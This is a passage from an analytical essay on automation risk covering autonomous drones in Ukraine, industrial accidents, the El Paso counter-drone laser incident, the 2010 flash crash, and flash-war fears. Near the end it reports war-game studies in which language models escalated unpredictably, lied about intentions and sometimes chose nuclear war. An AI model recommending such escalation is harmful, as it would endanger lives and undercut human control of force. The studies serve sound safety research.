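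Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the test as a one-off. Kokhanovskyy thinks the rules should change. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he has a commercial interest in showing that the technology works. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, also described more recent autonomous tests in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said they targeted fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians.

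The evidence from Libya is weaker. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the drones' programming allowed them to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had attacked or killed anyone in that mode. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack without an operator's command.

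### The military case for cutting the link

Armed forces want weapons that work without a radio link to a pilot, mainly because enemies jam the signal. Autonomy also protects pilots, who have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to Kramer. Some experts argue that weapons should eventually be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell hits whatever is below it, while a drone with a camera can at least check its target.

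An autonomous drone might be safer for civilians than an unguided shell, but using one in place of a piloted drone removes a person who might notice them. Better aim also helps civilians only if the attacker is not targeting civilian objects. Local officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

Some other ways to deal with jamming leave the choice of target to a person. Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, though its length limits their range. With other drones, the pilot selects the target and software controls only the final approach. Jamming is therefore a good reason to automate the final approach, but it is a reason to automate the choice of target only where no cable can reach and no radio link lasts long enough for a pilot to choose.

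### One error, many times

An autonomous weapon can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it. Scharre (2016) bases his case against removing the human on this risk in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He assumes that the weapon usually works, and defines its "damage potential" as the harm it could do when it fails, before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, where it operates, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to intervene.

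Identical weapons usually share the same software flaws, so one flaw can cause harm across a whole fleet. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line. Identical weapons can also share mechanical flaws, as with the ten sheared pins in South Africa's guns.

In simplified form:

Most wrong attacks possible = number of weapons with the flaw × shots each can fire before someone stops it

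Suppose 20 armed drones with four missiles each have software that mistakes buses for military trucks. If nobody can contact the drones, they could make up to 80 wrong attacks. If each drone fires once every two minutes and a supervisor can stop them all after four minutes, the maximum is about 40. If a person must approve every shot, notices the mistake after the first one and halts the fleet, only one wrong attack occurs.

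The drones in Zaporizhzhia explode on impact, so each can make only one mistaken attack. But Russia launches them in waves, and a flaw in their shared software could affect every drone in a wave.

Scharre says that controlling an autonomous system requires predicting what it will do and being able to correct it. Without a link, operators can't correct the system and can only predict what it will do, which is harder when the enemy is trying to confuse the software. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to stop drones recognising them. This may protect the tanks, but a confused drone could attack something else. The heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross want a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects operators cannot predict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*.

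Scharre's argument is weakest where it assumes that the operator would notice the error. He accepts that an operator may not realise anything is wrong until after the first bad attack, but argues that the operator can still prevent the next one. The crew of the Gettysburg did not, because after their first shot they still believed that the friendly jets were missiles. Approving each shot separately limits repeated errors only if the operator learns what the last shot hit before approving the next.

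## What industrial accidents show about automation

Operators cannot correct a machine if they do not know what it has just done, whether it is a missile battery or a nuclear reactor. Three well-studied accidents, in a power station, in hospitals and in airliners, show how people can lose control of machines they are watching closely. None involved a weapon, but accidents like them have shaped the main theories of why automated systems fail.

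### Three Mile Island: a misleading light

On 28 March 1979, water stopped flowing to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened automatically. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in 1979 that a light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close a valve, although it seemed to show that the valve had closed. The light was itself a safety measure, added after the same valve had stuck open a year before the accident.

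Emergency pumps started automatically and sent 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. But the operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, and one gauge showed a high water level. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, which left much of the reactor core without water for long periods. The commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left them alone.

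In this case, the automatic response was right, and the people who overrode it misunderstood what was happening. This suggests that a machine is not always safer if a person can overrule it.

The operators had little help in correcting their mistaken picture of the plant. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The emergency procedure did not explain that water would keep escaping until someone closed a separate block valve. Almost all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel still stayed inside the plant, largely because of physical barriers that worked regardless of what the operators believed.

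A gun-alert system has the same flaw as the light if it marks an alert "cancelled" when a reviewer presses the button but does not show whether the dispatcher and officers have acknowledged the cancellation.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. There was no official investigation. Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, from lawsuits and regulators' files.

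An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to physically stop the machine from running in a dangerous state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one programmer had written, partly by adapting code from an older machine. Several of the program's tasks could change the same data at once, so the machine's settings could depend on which task ran first.

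The Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks kept the error from hurting anyone. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The company put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explaining where the number came from.

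This confidence affected how people responded to the injuries. The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose could not have happened and that there had been no other incidents, although a Canadian clinic had reported one seven months earlier. AECL gave the same assurances after the first overdose in Tyler, and suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service, and the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

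AECL corrected individual faults as they were discovered, but another patient received an overdose in January 1987. The eventual repairs, which Leveson and Turner describe, included a separate hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and cuts off the beam after a single pulse, regardless of which software error caused the pulse.

Such a circuit is valuable because it is independent of the software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 treatments and the interlock fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a patient is harmed once in 10 million treatments. If the same software also runs the interlock, one error could cause both failures, and the risk could return to nearly one in 10,000. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

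Leveson and Turner also argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software. The Therac-20's code seemed safe because other parts of the machine kept its errors from causing harm. Similarly, gun detection software that is tolerable when it sends pictures to a reviewer could be lethal if the same code were connected to a weapon.

### The 737 MAX: pilots as the safety device

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from a single angle sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

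On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what followed. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it with switches on their control wheels, but about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died.

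Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crew had several apparent problems to sort out at once. Two cut-out switches would have disconnected the motor MCAS was using. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used them and landed safely, but they did not report using the switches, and the next pilots did not know about it.

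Ignorance of MCAS explains the second crash less well than the first. Boeing had sent all 737 MAX operators information about the system four months before Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) includes a finding about missing documentation, which the NTSB criticised as misleading because Boeing had sent this information.

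The Ethiopian pilots apparently used the cut-out switches, but by then MCAS had moved the stabiliser badly out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the stabiliser's motor to raise the nose, and MCAS activated again. A stop switch may therefore not be enough to regain control, because it does not undo what the machine has already done.

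Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but left out the stall warning and other alerts that a faulty sensor would produce, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the pilots in the crashes.

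A police force could make the same mistake by testing its reviewers on one clear picture at a time, then counting on them in an emergency, when the phone is ringing and several alerts are on the screen. If a safety case relies on a person's reaction, the test needs to include everything else that person will be dealing with.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. The last two changes limit the harm even when MCAS activates when it shouldn't.

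### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Such systems have complex interactions, in which parts affect one another in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step triggers the next with little time or slack to intervene.

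In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Jeffrey Ding explains why systems that are both tightly coupled and complex are so difficult to manage. Tight coupling requires central authority, because a small mishap can spread before people have time to discuss it, but complexity requires local authority, because only people who understand the system can work out what is happening. An organisation cannot fully meet both requirements.

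Three Mile Island looks like a good example of how human, design and mechanical failures can combine. Within days of the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six such failures that had together damaged the core, including a stuck valve and a backup water supply that someone had shut off.

There had been warnings before the accident. In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that core damage was quite possible if this happened at full power. A regulator and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody passed the warnings on to the plants. An earlier safety study had implied that the industry should expect such an accident within the 400 reactor-years it had already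 accumulated.

Perrow's theory survives this objection in a weaker form. It predicts that some combination of faults will eventually cause an accident, which can be true even if someone foresaw that particular combination. Engineers also write many warnings, and the important ones are easier to pick out after an accident. Still, the claim that an accident was inevitable is less convincing when a page of instructions to operators might have prevented it.

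The theory fits the other two cases less well. Each Therac-25 overdose was too fast to interrupt, but AECL had ten months between the first overdose and the second Tyler overdose to take the machine out of service. MCAS was tightly coupled, since it could start again within seconds, but a single faulty sensor was enough to set it off. The theory may apply better where machines owned by different organisations react to one another, as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash on US stock markets.

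### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Its proponents credit habits like learning from small failures and deferring to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Authority can be centralised during routine work and move to front-line staff in a crisis.

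All three accidents involved a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The warnings from Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island, AECL told hospitals using the Therac-25 that there had been no other incidents, and one Lion Air crew's solution never reached the next crew. Hospital physicists did much of the learning about the Therac-25 themselves, finding the problems, meeting as a group and pressing AECL to fix them.

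This theory is weak because almost any accident can look like a cultural failure in hindsight. Good habits also cannot make up for every bad design. The Lion Air pilots could hardly have drawn on expertise about a system that was missing from their manuals. Ding adds that many of the naval operations behind the theory took place outside combat, where commanders could protect safety from competing goals. A police commander facing a possible gunman cannot protect it in the same way.

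### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, later developed a theory of safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, acts on a model of the thing it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model is wrong. The controllers include managers and regulators as well as operators.

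Her method finds hazards by examining how each command could be dangerous. A controller might fail to give a necessary command, give an unsafe one, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the valve was closed, so they reduced the emergency cooling too soon. On the 737 MAX, the software relied on a false value for the aircraft's angle, and the Lion Air pilots did not know the software existed.

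This explains all three accidents better than the theories of Perrow and the high-reliability school, but partly because it is so flexible, since nearly any accident involves somebody who was mistaken about something. It is mainly useful to designers, who can ask these questions about a system before anyone gets hurt. For a counter-drone laser, they would ask what happens if the operator gives the order to fire just as a helicopter enters the beam's path, and how the operator would find out.

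The idea has carried over to recent work on AI. In 2026, Chin and colleagues made much the same feedback loop a requirement of control. Both accounts cover the feedback people receive, not only whether someone has the power to intervene.

### Decisions made years earlier

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that Perrow and the high-reliability theorists start their analysis too late. In the military cases he studies, they focus on how armed forces run a system once they have it, when buyers and contractors have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that estimated that 70% to 90% of these decisions are made at the concept stage.

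The US military has usually bought software through a waterfall process, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the product, and users try it out near the end. Ding says this causes accidents in three ways: confusing screens are left in place, developers do not learn how crews will use the system in practice, and known faults become too expensive to fix.

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

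In another case, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died in the collision. The ship's touch-screen controls let crew members at different stations take over the steering, and they lost track of which station controlled which propeller. In a Navy survey after the accident, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding also applies his theory to the Vincennes and to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

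As a counterexample, he describes planning software that the US Air Force had developed in short cycles with its users. The software scheduled flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the surge in flights overloaded it, engineers worked with users and made several fixes within 12 hours.

The evidence for this theory is suggestive but thin. If most military software comes from a waterfall process, that process will have produced safe systems as well as ones that had accidents, and Ding does not compare accident rates. Kabul was a single 17-day operation, and a scheduling error there was less dangerous than a mistaken missile launch. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command systems.

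The civilian accidents support his emphasis on early decisions. The firm that designed the Three Mile Island control room recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. AECL chose to omit interlocks years before the first overdose. But the accidents also suggest that involving users is not enough. Boeing put pilots in its simulator, but they missed the problem because the test left out most of the alarms. AECL responded to faults that users reported, but its corrections failed until it added independent hardware.

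For a school district or police force, this means involving reviewers, dispatchers and officers before signing a contract, and having them practise with failures as well as successes. Ding expects military AI to repeat many of these old problems, because contractors will still build the software and other people will have to use it. He accepts that AI also brings new risks, but thinks researchers have paid too little attention to the familiar ones.

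### Where the comparison weakens

A reactor stays in one place and obeys known physical laws, and a radiotherapy machine treats one patient at a time in a closed room. But the surroundings of a police drone or a school camera change constantly, and the people in them react to what the system does. For example, a student who sees armed officers may run, and the officers may take that as confirmation of the system's alert.

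Industrial machines also often have a safe state. The Therac-25 could switch off its beam, which would delay treatment. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and an armed emergency is similar because holding fire may leave an attacker free to kill. An interlock that always blocks force would protect bystanders from the machine but not from the attacker.

Failures are less random when someone is trying to cause them. Two sensors protect an airliner well because they rarely fail together by chance. An attacker can try to deceive both sensors in a counter-drone system at once, or trigger false alarms until the operators start ignoring alarms. Failure rates from ordinary use would then understate the risk.

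Civilian industry also has regulators and public accident reports, although the regulators are not always effective. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the nuclear regulator was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety its full attention. The US aviation regulator approved MCAS based on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Even so, investigators could recover data from both 737 MAX aircraft and publish a second-by-second account of what the software had done. The public record of the Kenwood incident is much less detailed. Without routine investigations of that kind, districts can learn little from each other's false alerts.

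## How a local incident spreads across agencies and machines

Escalation can mean that people or machines use more force, or that an incident spreads to more parties and places. Either can happen without the other. At Kenwood, police drew guns over a bag of crisps, but the incident stayed within one school. Hawaii's false missile alert reached a whole state, but nobody used force. The two also need different remedies, because rules on when officers may draw or fire limit force but don't stop one agency from closing an airport because of what another agency did.

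### A simple model of spread

Suppose that each response to an incident triggers *R* further responses on average. The original incident triggers *R* responses, those trigger *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the original incident, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

The total is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and only something outside the model, such as a correction or a shortage of parties left to respond, can contain the spread.

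The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured *R* for a civilian emergency, some responses matter far more than others, and *R* changes as people learn more. In the model, small reductions in *R* matter most when *R* is close to 1. Cutting *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 hardly changes it. A record without widespread incidents can also mislead. If responses occur at random (a Poisson distribution) and *R* is 0.9, about 41% of incidents trigger no response, so an agency could see several end this way before one spreads widely.

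Faster responses raise *R* because people have less time to cancel each one before it triggers the next. Once *R* is above 1, speed also determines how far an incident spreads before a correction arrives. Suppose every response triggers two more, and a correction stops everything after ten minutes. By then, there will be six responses if each round takes five minutes, and 62 if each round takes two.

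Shared false data also raises *R*, because people who hear the same mistake from several sources may think each source confirmed it independently. Unclear authority raises *R* too, because when nobody can call off the whole response, each agency has to protect itself against what the others might do.

### The balloon and the closure of El Paso

The El Paso closure grew out of a dispute over a laser. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been asking to review the military's safety data and run its own tests, according to Demirjian's *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*. The Pentagon had not satisfied those requests when Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using a borrowed military laser near Fort Bliss, an army base next to El Paso's airport. Officials had told the FAA that the laser would be used during a ten-day window but did not tell it when CBP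 was about to fire, according to The Independent's *How a party balloon sparked a feud between the FAA and Pentagon*.

A senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned Pentagon and CBP officials that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated laser use stopped, according to internal emails reviewed by The New York Times. On 9 February 2026, CBP officers fired at what they thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. A US official said in Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) that it now appears to have been a party balloon. The Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

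The following night, the FAA banned all flights within ten nautical miles of El Paso, up to about 18,000 feet, for ten days. It did not explain why, even to its own staff in the city. NOTUS's *‘Mass Confusion’* draws on nearly 100 official messages from that night, which show that the FAA's local air traffic manager could tell the airport only what was in the official notice. Airport managers called the police in case stranded passengers caused trouble, and arranged for 12 more officers and two dog teams to arrive in the early morning. Airport security officials were ready to call in their entire local staff for crowd control.

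Early that morning, an airport security manager shared an intelligence assessment from the Department of Homeland Security, which had come through the port authority for New York and New Jersey. It described efforts to counter drones from Mexico and cited the FAA as one of its sources. It also described the FAA as coordinating with the Defense Department, although the FAA had closed the airspace because the two could not agree. Someone at the airport could easily have mistaken the assessment for independent confirmation of a drone threat.

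The mayor told The Texas Tribune (2026) that medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, and that surgical equipment did not reach the city's hospitals. The airport reported 14 cancelled flights. The FAA lifted the ban at 7 am, after less than eight hours, under pressure from the White House. The government said that a cartel drone had entered US airspace and that the threat was over. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this was not what Congress had been told.

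CBP fired a laser at a balloon, and by morning the consequences had reached an airport, the police, airlines and hospitals, though the use of force had barely escalated. Most of the disruption came from the FAA's closure of the airspace, not the laser. The FAA could not make CBP stop firing, so it kept aircraft out of the way. But the total ban harmed medical transport to guard against an uncertain risk to aircraft, and the FAA could have exempted medical flights.

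### The drone at Fort Hancock

Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates the incident to Wednesday 25 February, while Fortune (2026) dates it to Thursday. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said the drone had seemed threatening and was flying in military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. CBP had reportedly not told the soldiers about the flight.

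This time the laser destroyed an aircraft, but the incident spread less. The FAA expanded an existing flight restriction around the town. Commercial flights were unaffected, and medical and search-and-rescue aircraft could still fly with permission from air traffic control.

People fired the laser in both incidents. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers hit what they were aiming at but had misidentified it, as the Patriot crews had in 2003, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. At El Paso, the officers also misidentified their target, and the agencies had not settled who could decide when to fire.

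### Coordination or permission

Federal law requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA before using new counter-drone technology, and places a similar requirement on Homeland Security, which includes CBP. The agencies disagreed about whether this meant they needed the FAA's permission. Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson told senators, "This was not a failure," according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). He argued that the law requires coordination but not approval, that the Pentagon had been sharing technical data with the FAA for more than 14 months, and that it had notified the FAA before the laser was fired.

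Senator Tim Kaine replied that the notice had reportedly come only minutes beforehand. Senator Jack Reed said somebody had made a mistake, possibly the FAA, but that coordination had clearly failed. Kristi Noem, then head of Homeland Security, called the operation a joint mission and said the agencies were still working on their communication (Funk, 2026, *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones*).

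Ditlevson may be right about the law, but that would not make the arrangement safe. A duty to consult does not settle who decides if the agencies still disagree afterwards. The Pentagon could keep allowing use of the laser, the FAA could close the airspace, and neither could stop the other. This divided command left each agency with only drastic options.

The FAA accepted the lasers in April after watching a demonstration. In June, a New Mexico congressman was still trying to get an official report on the El Paso airport closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

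On 9 November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems, supply data on any dangers it finds and recommend ways to reduce them, according to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). It can still restrict airspace if it wants further protection. The departments will also share data and collaborate on field tests, according to Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*.

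The departments have not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether the FAA can veto a system or only close the airspace around it. If it can only close the airspace, the agencies could reach the same standoff again, though earlier consultation makes that less likely. The agreement may also do little to prevent another incident like the one at Fort Hancock, because assessing a laser in advance does not help soldiers identify whose drone is overhead. However, the announcement mentions measures to keep aircraft and counter-drone operations apart. These might include telling crews about other agencies' flights as they happen, but nobody has said so publicly.

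UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* reports that an FAA official told Reuters the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures, and that it could approve some police systems in as little as 24 hours. Fast approval makes agencies less likely to go ahead without asking, but it leaves the FAA less time to find problems.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

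In Texas, people took every step, sometimes hours or days apart. Automated trading programs can set off a chain reaction much faster. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

Staff at the two main US market regulators published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September. Markets were already falling when a large investor set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

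This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). At one point these programs traded about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Their trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster and gave them more contracts to pass around.

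Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the investor's program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The price fell by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in E-Mini futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover, even though the investor's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause had broken the loop without anyone finding or changing the programs involved. But it covered only the E-Mini, and a second shortage of buyers was already developing in individual shares.

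The investor's program followed its rule correctly. The problem arose from how other programs reacted to its sales, so testing the program alone would probably not have revealed it. The same could be true of automated systems that different agencies buy separately and then run in the same place.

### Could there be a flash war?

Some researchers fear that autonomous weapons could interact in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of a "flash war", in which several countries have automated their defences and a single error could start a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to interrupt. The markets recovered quickly in 2010, but deaths in a flash war would be permanent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme hypothetical version in which huge drone fleets enforce pre-programmed red lines.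 One violation triggers an automatic response, which violates a deeper red line, and eventually the war kills almost everyone.

No flash war has ever happened, so the case that one could happen rests largely on the comparison with markets. Weapons differ from trading programs in ways that make a flash war less likely. A program can trade the same contract repeatedly, but a missile takes time to arrive and can be fired only once, so a battery that runs out can't continue the spiral. Trading programs were also free to deal with one another, whereas a flash war requires at least two governments to let weapons attack each other's forces without approval. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments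 do not cover conventional weapons, and a leader might formally be in control even with only two minutes to read a screen.

The E-Mini traders all used the same exchange, which could pause all of them at once. War is more dangerous than trading because two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can pause them both, and each may fear that the other will use a pause to attack.

Faster machines could also shorten or lengthen a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that a country afraid of losing quickly to autonomous forces might turn to nuclear weapons sooner, but accepts that autonomous systems could also give leaders more time. Faster detection, for instance, could add a few minutes to check a warning.

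The argument is a good reason to require a limit or a pause when automatic weapons respond to each other. It is a much weaker basis for predicting a war, because nobody knows how often such weapons would set each other off or how soon they would run out of ammunition.

A small, non-lethal version could happen in a city. Suppose a police force launches a camera drone whenever its sensors detect an unknown drone, and the sensors don't recognise the force's own drones. Each launch would trigger another until the force ran out of drones. The launch rule and the sensors might each have worked when tested separately. A shared list of friendly drones would prevent the loop, and a limit on automatic launches would contain it.

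### Crisis simulations with language models

Armed forces are also starting to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for analysis and planning. Researchers have therefore tested whether the models' advice would make a crisis worse. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

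In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Both sides also announced their intentions and were free to lie. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

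GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that is restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently in an emergency.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and only that model was told it was an accident. The opponent could see the action but not the intention behind it, much as the soldiers at Fort Hancock could see a drone but not who had sent it or why. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident escalated a nuclear move by GPT-5.2 that was already extreme.

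Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice on single decisions instead of running a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

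These rates look much lower than Payne's, partly because a long game offers many chances to escalate. If a model had an independent 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, it would do so at least once in 79% of 15-turn games.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although the researchers changed just the order of the options, so a single run is weak evidence of how a model will behave next time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made nuclear choices more common.

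Simulations like these are weak evidence about real emergencies. Payne's games had winners and losers, and a model that conceded ground was likely to lose. The instructions also told models to play characters, in some cases an unpredictable risk-taker. No humans played the same games, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful. An earlier US–China war game without nuclear options provides some evidence that they might be. Models in that game could be more aggressive than national security experts, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary.

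The models in Payne's games also made the decisions themselves, while a real adviser has to persuade somebody. People readily accept a machine's advice, so this is only a partial safeguard, but a colleague or another agency may still object. Local emergencies also involve very different decisions, such as how many officers a dispatcher should send and what to tell them. There is no evidence that a language model was involved in the incidents at Kenwood, El Paso or Fort Hancock.

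A more relevant test would give a model the dispatcher's job. Researchers could send it a false gun alert, then cancel it, and count the officers it sent and the other agencies it warned before and after the cancellation. That would give a rough estimate of *R* for one link in the chain. They would need to repeat each test many times and run it with human dispatchers for comparison.

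## Armed police robots and drones

Police departments increasingly send machines as well as officers to emergencies. Tucson, Arizona, is starting a year-long trial of remotely flown drones that its police chief expects to arrive in two to three minutes on average, according to KJZZ's *Tucson launches drone program to assist police and fire departments* (2026). Those drones carry only cameras, but a few police robots and school drones can hurt people. In the cases below, a person decides when to use force, but software could already do much of the rest.

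### How a remote machine applies force

Someone in authority orders the use of force, and an operator then steers the machine into position and triggers the weapon. EFF's *Drones and robots* explains that the operator usually sees through the machine's own camera. An officer in the room can hear a hostage shout and turn to see who is behind the suspect. A camera with a 90-degree view shows only a quarter of the machine's surroundings, and the operator may not think to turn the camera.

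Delay also limits the operator's control. The machine keeps moving while the video reaches the operator, the operator reacts, and the command travels back. Some school drones fly at up to 50 mph indoors, or about 22 metres per second. If the total delay were half a second, a figure used only for illustration, a drone at that speed would travel 11 metres before responding to what the operator saw, while a ground robot at walking pace would travel less than one metre.

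Automation is furthest along in flight. Some drones and robots can move without continuous steering, and software can map a building and track objects in it. Aiming is the next step, and some drones in Ukraine already steer their own final approach once a pilot has picked the target. If a police drone could fly, track and aim by itself, the operator would only have to decide whether to fire. If the operator no longer made that decision, the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

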